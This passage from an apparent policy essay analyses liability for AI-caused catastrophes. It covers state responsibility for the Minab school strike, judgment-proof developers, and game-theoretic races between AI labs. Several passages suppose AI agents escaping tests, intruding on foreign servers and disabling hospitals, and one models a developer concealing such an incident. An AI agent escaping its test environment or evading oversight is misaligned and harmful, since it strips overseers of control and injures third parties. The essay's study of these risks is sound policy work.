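If Firm A had released the model openly, it could say that it sold nothing and that Firm B had altered the model. Experts could test the second claim by running the original model and Firm B's version to see whether both attack. The victims' better argument may be that the release itself was careless, because Firm A gave up any power to switch the model off. Open release could also make the loss larger, since other people's copies would keep running after Firm B had shut down its own.

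If the model's origin is unknown, Firm A keeps its $41 billion, and those who suffered the $300 billion in losses bear them. American law offers one possible way around this. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills each mother had taken. But the pills were interchangeable, while AI models behave differently from one another, so applying the rule to AI developers would stretch it considerably.

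Insured victims might recover more if the catastrophe's origin stayed unknown and their government accused nobody, because an insurer would then find it harder to invoke an exclusion for state-backed attacks.

Suppose a state laboratory in State X built the agent and sold it to Firm B. Whether the laboratory is an organ of the state depends largely on State X's own law, and a state-owned company often is not. If it is an organ, its carelessness is attributed to State X, and the victims' governments need not prove that State X failed to supervise it. They would still have to identify an obligation that State X broke, and no AI treaty makes a state strictly liable as the satellite treaty does.

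Individual victims might do better in national courts, because selling software is a commercial act, but they could find it as hard to collect as Missouri has. A payment proportionate to the Cosmos 954 settlement would be $63 billion, more than Firm A could ever have paid, but the Soviet Union's refusal to pay compensation after Chernobyl is an equally good precedent.

### Armed forces and the school in Minab

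Armed forces using AI have already killed civilians in an attack where the software's role is disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American forces had used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

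The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, but officials involved in it spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. American databases listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had apparently cut the school off from the base next door by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven received the outdated entry and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some officers had expected Maven to flag stale records, for reasons that are unclear. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch.

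Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The platform also contained Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human kept the final decision. The retired American general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final call, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

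### Why the software does not change who answers

The strike on the school was an act of the United States whether a human or Maven effectively chose the target. Under settled law, armed forces are organs of the state, so their official conduct is the state's own. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare also makes a state "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and international courts apply that rule as customary international law.

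The reasoning behind it applies well to software. A government chooses its soldiers' tools, supplies the data and decides how long anyone has to check a target. If a faulty recommendation relieved a government of responsibility, it could escape responsibility by automating more. Maven's bad entry is like a bad map in this respect. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials had relied on outdated maps, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

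In another recent example Torpey mentions, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot falsely reported that it was carrying nuclear weapon parts. If they had boarded it, China's complaint would have been against the United States, no matter who made the chatbot.

Attributing a strike to a state does not make it unlawful. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and an honest mistake after proper checks is not a breach. The use of AI matters here as evidence of how carefully commanders checked. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission judged that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

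That judgment looks sound, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court would apply, and the mission has no power to make anyone pay. It urged the United States and Iran to compensate victims fully, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

Political attribution has been much less orderly. A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the United States and Israel to assess their responsibility and publish the findings. President Trump blamed Iran in March, although some Pentagon staff had known within hours that American missiles hit the school. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and nobody has reported any compensation.

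### What remains of the supplier's liability

In principle, a state's responsibility under international law does not release the company that supplied the software, but American courts have made such companies very hard to sue. The closest precedent also concerns Iranian civilians. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system, and in 1992 a federal appeal court dismissed both claims. The statute that lets people sue the government excludes claims arising from wartime combat, and the judges thought that letting relatives sue the manufacturers instead would defeat the purpose of that exclusion.

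In a 1996 settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians on the flight without accepting liability. Iran had brought the case under aviation treaties, which would not cover a school.

Contractors sometimes have to pay damages. In 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. A software supplier is in a stronger position, because that case was about the actions of a contractor's staff. American law also protects a supplier whose equipment followed detailed specifications that the government had approved, provided the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

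That proviso probably gives a claimant the best chance. If Palantir had known that officers expected Maven to catch stale records, and had not told them otherwise, it would be harder to blame the government alone. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to Torpey, but American courts generally do not let claimants use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness. Causation would also be hard to prove, since the school had been on the military's lists for years and might have been hit without Maven.

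A claim against Anthropic would be weaker still, because its model was one component of another company's platform. Amodei's uncertainty also suggests that a developer may not know what its model does once an army is using it. The army then holds the records that could show whether the developer was at fault.

In the last version of the case, State Y's armed forces were running Firm A's agent when it disabled the hospitals. State Y would owe reparation for the whole loss if the operation broke international law, as a deliberate attack on foreign hospitals would. The victims would then have a stronger legal claim than in any other version, but they would probably recover the least money. State Y's immunity would block most lawsuits, insurers could refuse to pay under their policy exclusions, and Firm A could argue that it was not responsible for a military operation.

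The clearest modern example of a state paying on this scale is Iraq, which paid $52.4 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, about 15% of the $352.5 billion claimants sought. Iraq had lost the war, and the UN Security Council took a share of its oil revenue until 2022. The Council could not impose such a scheme on the United States, China or Russia, because each can veto it.

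## Whether the threat of liability makes companies more careful

In the invented case, Firm A could pay its victims only about a seventh of what they lost. Firm A knows this in advance, so its limited means also affect how much it will spend on preventing a catastrophe.

### The model for one company

Economists describe this choice with a simple model. A company spends x on care, such as testing and security, and spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident. After an accident, claimants manage to hold the company liable with probability q. It then pays the loss, L, or everything it has, W, whichever is smaller. The company picks the x that gives the lowest total of

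x + p(x) × q × min(L, W).

Society also bears whatever the company doesn't pay, so the best level of care for everyone together is the x that minimises

x + p(x) × L.

The two formulas agree if q is 1 and W is at least as large as L. If q is lower, or W is smaller than L, an extra dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society as a whole, so the company spends too little on care.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how liability affects people whose assets are too small to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Such people are too careless and take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

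A low probability of being held liable (q) is a separate problem, known as the disappearing defendant. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize scholars for using that term and "judgment proof" as synonyms. The two problems need different remedies. Better logs can raise q, for example, but they don't increase the assets a firm has to pay damages (W).

Suppose that $1 billion of testing would cut the chance that Firm A's agent causes the $300 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls by

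(0.01 − 0.005) × $300 billion = $1.5 billion,

so the testing is worth its price. But if victims have even odds of holding Firm A liable, and Firm A has $40 billion, testing saves Firm A only

0.005 × 0.5 × $40 billion = $0.1 billion.

A company that cared only about money would not test. The table shows how much Firm A would save under other assumptions.

| Chance of being held liable | Firm A can pay $40 billion | Firm A can pay $300 billion |
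|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.1 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 100% | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Only the last figure exceeds the $1 billion cost, so Firm A would test only if it had both perfect evidence and unlimited money.

These figures assume strict liability, under which testing makes an accident less likely but does not affect q. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so testing would remove Firm A's whole expected bill instead of halving it. If claims have an even chance of succeeding, that saves $0.2 billion, which is still less than the test costs. Shavell shows that the judgment-proof problem is generally milder under negligence for this reason. If claims against a careless developer always succeeded, the developer would need $100 billion in assets for testing to be worth its cost under negligence, and $200 billion under strict liability. The advantage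 of negligence shrinks if a court doesn't know that careful companies run the test, or if the results would help claimants.

Nobody has measured how likely AI developers are to be held liable when they should be. The closest evidence comes from self-driving and driver-assistance systems. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the makers of these systems escaped liability in most cases. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a US jury for the first time found Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot. Some of the earlier defendants may have deserved to win, so this record is only weak evidence that the likelihood is low.

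### Texas oil producers who had to buy insurance

The best test of the model comes from Texas, where thousands of small companies produce oil and gas. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that about four-fifths of them earned less than $1.4 million in 2001, while a blowout, in which drillers lose control of a well, can cost tens of millions. The state failed to collect 68% of the penalties it imposed in 2001 and 2002, mostly because the companies had gone bankrupt.

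A law passed in June 2001 required every producer to post a bond, and almost all of them bought one from an insurer. If a producer went out of business and left pollution behind, the insurer would pay the state up to the value of the bond. Insurers typically charged 1–2.5% of that value a year, but could charge more than 10–15% if a producer had weak finances or a bad safety record. In Boomhower's example, a producer with five wells would pay $330 a year if the insurer thought it was safe and $2,475 if not.

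Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal month depended on when it had first applied. Boomhower could therefore compare similar companies that became subject to the rule at different times, and separate the rule's effect from that of changes in the oil price. The results below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, which accompanies the version published in 2019.

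| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5–7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down 5% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 23% |
| Unplugged wells left by departing producers | Down from about 0.08 to 0.025 per lease |
| Blowouts | Down 69%, or 51% measured against Louisiana |

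The drop in violations came from small producers. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports no meaningful change among large producers. This fits the model, because a company that could already pay for its damage had little new reason to be careful.

The blowout figures are the least reliable. Boomhower had them only for the whole state, because blowouts were hard to match accurately to companies. An attempt in the 2015 thesis linked about 40% of blowouts to the small companies that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas. If those companies had stopped having blowouts, the total would have fallen by only about 40%, so larger companies must have become more careful too, or something else contributed. The comparison with Louisiana is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 5% to one of nearly 100%.

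Firm A is much larger than a Texas driller, but it is about as poorly funded for the loss it might cause. Having $40 billion to cover a $300 billion loss is like a driller having $1.3 million to cover a $10 million blowout. The Texas remedy transfers less well to AI. Insurers in Texas could judge a producer by its past violations, and a small producer could cover all its wells with a bond of $25,000 to $250,000. AI insurers have no comparable record to judge by, and they sell far too little coverage for a catastrophe.

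Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring companies to carry liability insurance makes them more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, but less careful if insurers can't, because the insurer's money is then at risk instead of their own. An AI insurer could look at smaller events, such as agents escaping from tests, to judge how careful a company is, but nobody knows how well these events predict a catastrophe.

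Part of the gain in Texas came from companies with the worst records, which tended to leave. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies that could pay for their accidents. If every frontier developer is too poor to pay for a catastrophe, no better-funded rival can take over.

### Parent companies that escaped liability

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when American law made parent companies less liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeal courts had held that a parent company must pay an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup costs if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility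 itself.

Other appeal courts had already applied a narrow rule, so the ruling changed little for plants in their regions. Akey and Appel compared those plants with plants in the regions where parents gained protection, adjusting for the parent company and the chemicals involved. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground and took 15–17% fewer steps to reduce pollution by changing their production processes. Their output did not rise. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health, where the parent's liability mattered most.

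This is closer to the position of an AI developer, since many of the parents were large corporations. It also supports one of Shavell's remedies, extending liability to a richer party that can influence the dangerous company. For Firm A, that party might be a large investor with seats on its board.

But Superfund claims were a familiar cost, averaging $43 million per site, and managers had watched other companies pay them. Even then, the ruling changed pollution by less than 10%. The threat was weaker for very large claims. The government sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and it recovered a fraction of the money. A developer considering the risk of a $300 billion claim has more reason to expect bankruptcy than an ordinary bill.

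Akey and Appel also found that the increase came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. This finding probably does apply to AI companies, because they pay heavily in shares and options. Options in particular reward a large success without imposing a matching loss for a disaster.

### Moving the danger into smaller companies

A company can also respond to liability by getting someone else to do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries where illness may appear decades after a worker's exposure, by which time a small employer may have closed. They linked the stricter liability of the 1970s to substantial changes in how many small companies entered risky industries. But they counted new companies and did not observe large ones handing over dangerous work, and small companies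 can also enter an industry for ordinary market reasons.

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of sales of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. As wells aged and earned less, they tended to pass to low-value companies. The wells that were sold produced about as much afterward as other wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. Smaller companies can sometimes run an old well more cheaply, so not every sale is an attempt to avoid the cost of plugging.

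Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Diversified Energy owned about 68,000 wells and had a stock-market value of $1.14 billion, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026). Even at the lowest typical cost, plugging them all would take

68,000 × $20,000 ≈ $1.4 billion,

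more than the whole company was worth.

Large corporate groups may do something similar inside their own structure. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The correlation may arise because companies with dirtier businesses need more subsidiaries.

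An AI developer could shed only some risks this way. A tiny company can't afford to train a frontier model, and the developer will want to keep the model. But deployment is easy to hand over, so the developer could leave the riskiest uses to small firms like the one in the hospital example, which had only $5 million.

### Cases where liability changed little

The evidence on toxic spills in American states is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared states that made polluters strictly liable with those that did not. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases, but only after a statistical correction for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. The correction is reasonable, because states with many spills have more reason to adopt strict liability, but the result depends on getting it right. For some chemicals, such as halogenated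 solvents, strict liability did not help explain the number of spills after accounting for how many factories a state had and what they made.

DuPont is a more worrying example. For decades, the chemical company released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, from a plant in West Virginia. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales read internal documents disclosed in court and concluded, in a 2017 paper, that the pollution had been a rational decision. Given a realistic chance of being caught, polluting was cheaper for DuPont than stopping, even though stopping would have cost less than the harm to people's health. DuPont also controlled most of the information about what it was doing, so q in the model was low partly because of its own choices. An AI developer that holds all the logs is in the same position.

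### What the model leaves out

**Reputation.** Customers can leave Firm A without waiting for a court, so reputation may still deter it when q is low. But Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would explain, with little sign of a separate penalty to reputation. Pollution often harms people other than the polluter's customers, whereas an AI developer's customers would worry about the same failure in their own systems, so the reputational loss would probably be greater.

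A catastrophe might also destroy a company worth much more than it could pay out in damages. If Firm A's owners valued it at $200 billion, and a catastrophe would certainly leave it worthless, testing would save them

0.005 × $200 billion = $1 billion,

which equals its cost, even if nobody ever sued. This makes the worked example look too pessimistic for the most valuable developers, since investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. It relies on managers believing that a catastrophe would finish the company, though, and they could point to counterexamples. BP survived the Deepwater Horizon spill, and the Japanese state kept TEPCO going after Fukushima.

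A Texas producer that could not get a bond could not renew its licence. The penalty applied before any accident, so it did not depend on claimants proving anything or on how much the producer owned. A government could likewise bar Firm A from releasing its agent until it had done the $1 billion of testing, whatever the values of q and W. Shavell notes that this works only as well as the regulator understands which precautions matter.

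The regulator must also be willing to carry out the threat. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes regulators easing enforcement against distressed oil, gas and coal companies, because a bankruptcy could leave taxpayers to pay for the clean-up. A government whose ministries run on Firm A's models would have a similar reason to hesitate.

Managers who would not lose much if their company failed may still fear prison, which Shavell suggests as a remedy when fines are not a strong enough deterrent. But the outcomes of the criminal cases over Bhopal and Fukushima give them little reason to fear it.

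Personal liability seems to change behavior when people expect it to apply. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers of the 1860s and 1870s, when new marriage laws protected some families' property from a husband's debts. Banks whose managers had married after the change took more risk. Those bankers knew what they could lose if their bank failed, whereas an AI executive would have to imagine an unprecedented prosecution over decisions shared with dozens of colleagues.

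Employees who object to a project can refuse to work on it, warn outsiders or keep documents that later prove a case. Warning outsiders and keeping documents raise the chance that the company is held liable, because they weaken its control over the evidence. But managers can set aside a warning raised inside the company. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers received an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike Fukushima Daiichi, and executives asked for more study instead of building defences.

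Employees also cannot object to a danger they do not recognise, and OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test run in June 2026.

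## How expected blame affects a race between rival developers

Even without competitors, a company may skip safety work because it expects to pay for only part of the damage from a disaster. A race adds another reason to skip it, since careful work may let a rival take the market.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose Firm A is racing Firm C to release the first AI agent that can run a whole business department. The winner gains $100 billion and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same effort, each has an even chance, worth $50 billion. If one firm rushes while the other stays careful, its chance rises to three quarters, but skipping tests adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a $300 billion disaster.

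By rushing alone, Firm A gains

(0.75 − 0.5) × $100 billion = $25 billion.

Firm A can pay $40 billion in damages, and victims have an even chance of holding it liable, so rushing also adds an expected bill of

0.02 × 0.5 × $40 billion = $0.4 billion.

To cancel out the gain, the bill after a disaster would have to reach

$25 billion / (0.02 × 0.5) = $2,500 billion,

more than eight times the loss itself.

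Firm A also does better by rushing if Firm C rushes, because staying careful would leave it only a one-in-four chance of winning. The table shows each firm's expected gain in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected bill.

| | Firm C is careful | Firm C rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A 50, C 50 | A 25, C 74.6 |
| Firm A rushes | A 74.6, C 25 | A 49.6, C 49.6 |

Both firms therefore rush. Each has the same even chance of winning as if both had been careful, but is $0.4 billion worse off. The risk of disaster is 4 percentage points higher, which costs society $12 billion on average. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* calls the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma because all of them might prefer to slow down, but none can trust the others to do it. It also quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who described "dragging my feet" on AI until he concluded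 that it would happen with or without him.

In the one-company model, perfect evidence and unlimited money were enough to make Firm A careful. They are not enough here. If victims always won and Firm A could pay everything, its expected bill for rushing would be

0.02 × $300 billion = $6 billion,

still far below $25 billion. Liability makes Firm A count its victims' losses, but the $25 billion comes out of Firm C's pocket, and no court will make Firm A pay that back. Fear for the company's survival doesn't close the gap either. If the owners value Firm A at $200 billion and a disaster would leave it worthless, 2 extra points of risk cost them $4 billion.

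Liability deters rushing more effectively when the prize is small. Rushing is worth a quarter of the prize, so a $0.4 billion bill would deter Firm A only if the prize were below $1.6 billion, and a $6 billion bill only if it were below $24 billion.

### How much speed a little danger buys

The example assumes that a developer can raise its chance of winning by 25 points by accepting 2 more points of danger. In an older model, speed is far more dangerous and blame has a larger effect.

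*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

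The three researchers worked out the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that figure is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
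| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In this table, a disaster is more likely with more rivals or more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is also more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does so to stay in front.

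Nobody bears any blame in this model, because a disaster is worth 0 to every team no matter who caused it. It is easy to add a penalty, b, that falls only on the team responsible. When no team knows anyone's capability, the safety level becomes

s = (μ(1 + b)/n + b) / (e + b).

Firm A's expected penalty after a disaster is $20 billion, half of $40 billion. That is a fifth of the $100 billion prize, so b = 0.2. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this penalty raises safety from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%. The chance of disaster reaches zero once the expected penalty is as large as the prize.

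Blame has this much effect because a team must accept about one percentage point of extra danger for each percentage point it adds to its chance of winning. Nobody has measured this tradeoff for real AI developers, and it probably differs between precautions. Turning on a monitoring system or keeping logs takes little time and may remove a lot of danger, so even a modest expected penalty could persuade a racing firm to do it. Six months of extra testing would delay the firm far more, so the same penalty would hardly affect that decision.

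### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten every competitor into slowing down. In its model, two players, meant to represent the United States and China, decide when to deploy a very powerful AI system. Waiting makes the system safer, but whoever deploys first takes almost everything. If the system fails, both suffer the same loss, D. Because waiting doesn't protect a player from a rival's failure, the risk of D exists whether the player deploys first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two.

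Say that deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of going safely, and that failure would cost each player $150 billion. Racing players deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than

$10 billion / 0.9 ≈ $11 billion.

Somebody who cared about both players would count the full $300 billion and wait until the prize was worth

($10 billion + 0.1 × $300 billion) / 0.9 ≈ $44 billion.

A liability that falls only on the player who deploys breaks the symmetry. Tan shows that this liability must equal 2D, here $300 billion, for the racing players to wait as long as they should. A $40 billion liability would raise the racing threshold only to about $16 billion.

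Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D as security against a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum would still help. The developer would put money into a locked account before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This proposal is more promising than Tan's own formula suggests. The formula charges the developer only if the system fails, which happens one time in ten in the example. A developer that is sure to lose its deposit for skipping the certificate would need to post only

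0.1 × $300 billion = $30 billion,

which Firm A could afford. The scheme needs a certifier that can recognise an unsafe system and a government willing to keep the money. Tan also warns that a player who expects to lose everything by coming second may treat the deposit as the price of winning.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a different model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader stops to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

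Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan because they assume a firm can respond to its rival. In their model, firms see each other's progress and can speed up again, so cheating wins only a short lead. Tan's players each make one irreversible choice, so the loser cannot respond. AI development so far looks more like repeated releases, but developers who expect one decisive breakthrough will behave as Tan describes.

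Even in the hopeful model, firms have reason to hold back only if the danger is very large. If both firms' profits grow by 40% a year when both race and by 20% a year when both keep pace with safety, pacing is better for the two firms together only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 20% a year. Firms that cared only about their own profits would race despite a 5% annual risk, which the public would find appalling. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms took any of society's losses into account, as liability is meant to make them do.

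Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two reasons a developer goes too fast. The developer bears only part of the danger it creates, and it wants to beat its rivals. Gan's scenario has three labs, and its main numbers are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements.

| What the labs do | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
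|---|---|---|
| Race | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts all the danger its research adds for the three labs | Between the other two | 33% |
| Follow one common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

The middle row shows roughly what perfect liability among the labs would achieve. Such liability would cut the risk by more than half but leave it more than five times as high as a common limit would. Gan also ran the scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common limit lowers that to 4%, and the desire to win explains less of the difference than it does in the 75% case.

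In Gan's model, when labs spend more on safety, they also put more computing power into capability research, which offsets part of the safety gain. If every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. A lawsuit that frightens developers into hiring more safety staff could therefore also lead them to race faster.

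The party that pays the damages may also pass the cost on to others. Under one set of assumptions in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the provider of an AI model liable changes nobody's safety spending, because the provider charges higher fees to the companies that build on its model. Under other assumptions, liability can raise or lower safety spending.

All these models assume that developers decide rationally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. Volunteers in a game may not behave like company boards, but the result suggests that the threat of blame may deter a developer least when it is losing.

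### When suspicion falls on the wrong developer

In the examples so far, victims may fail to prove their case, but they never blame the wrong company. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a government that can make that mistake. One of several possible attackers gets a chance to strike. The government sees an imperfect clue, such as the style of malicious code, and decides whom to punish. It benefits from punishing the culprit and loses from punishing someone innocent, so it punishes only when it is sure enough. It can miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

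Their main finding is that attackers can hide behind one another. Suppose that Firms A and C are equally likely to let an agent escape, and that the traces fit both. After an escape, the chance that Firm C was responsible is 50%. If Firm A becomes three times as careless, that chance drops to

1 / (3 + 1) = 25%.

Firm C now has less to fear and can be more careless itself. Wolitzky made the same point about states to MIT News, saying that if the United States always retaliates against Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. After July 2026, OpenAI is a natural suspect for any unexplained intrusion by AI agents. Other developers may feel a little safer as a result, though there is no evidence that any has acted on it.

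Better detective work can make deterrence worse, in two ways.

If a regulator's alarm detects only Firm A's escaped agents, every alarm points to Firm A, which expects punishment and takes care. Suppose engineers then extend the alarm to Firm C's agents, but it doesn't show whose agent set it off. If the two firms' agents escape equally often, the regulator can be only 50% sure which firm is responsible. If it needs to be 60% sure before punishing, it now punishes neither firm, so neither has a reason to be careful.

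Better forensic evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose Firm A caused 70 of 100 incidents that left the same kind of trace. The regulator is 70% sure of Firm A's guilt in each one, which is enough for it to punish the firm every time. A new forensic test then proves Firm A's guilt in 30 of its 70 cases and shows nothing in the others. Firm A caused 40 of the 70 incidents still in doubt, or 57%, which is below the regulator's threshold for punishment. The regulator now punishes Firm A for only 30 of the 70 incidents it caused. This deters Firm A less, though it is fairer because the firm is no longer punished for the 30 incidents it did not cause.

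In the model, deterrence improves if the government detects more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart, or raises fewer false alarms. It also improves if the government can commit to a policy in advance, for instance by announcing that 57% will be enough.

Baliga and colleagues wrote about deliberate attackers, but most of their reasoning also applies to AI developers, who choose how much risk to run even though they don't choose to have an accident. The main difference is that investigators can often use a developer's logs to determine who was responsible. If every developer had to preserve its logs and open them to an investigator after a serious incident, a careless firm could no longer count on suspicion falling on someone else.

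### Hiding an incident

A race also changes what a developer does after something has gone wrong. Suppose that Firm A's agents escape from a test and enter a foreign company's server, and only Firm A knows. If it reports the incident, an investigation will delay its release and cut its chance of winning by 5 points, which costs

0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion.

Suppose Firm A is racing a rival, and reporting a safety problem would cause a delay that costs it $5 billion. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out, and fines, lawsuits and lost customers would then cost it $10 billion. The expected cost of silence is $2 billion, so Firm A keeps quiet. Without a rival, the delay might cost only $1 billion in late sales, and Firm A would report. To make it report during the race, the law would have to raise the cost of discovery above $25 billion or the chance of discovery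 above 50%. Raising the chance looks more practical, and the law could do this by protecting employees who speak out and requiring routine inspection of logs.

OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion partly contradicts this, since it appears to have warned dozens of other organisations, some of which might otherwise never have found out. But it did so after the intrusion had become public, when silence was riskier.

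Researchers disagree about how much rival developers should know about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so secrecy makes restraint harder. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so knowing a rival's capabilities can tempt them to take risks but can't help them respond to its moves. Developers that release a new AI model every few months can respond, which favours openness. Incident reports also mostly reveal failures rather than capabilities, although a report that an agent broke into a well-defended network does show rivals how capable the agent is.

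### What shared liability would add

Friedman's proposal to make other developers pay what the responsible one cannot is meant to give them a reason to monitor one another. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or set up a joint insurer, as large American law firms have done, and charge careless members more. They could also share alignment tools (software that detects or restrains dangerous behaviour in AI systems). Developers have little reason to share these tools now because competitors can copy them freely.

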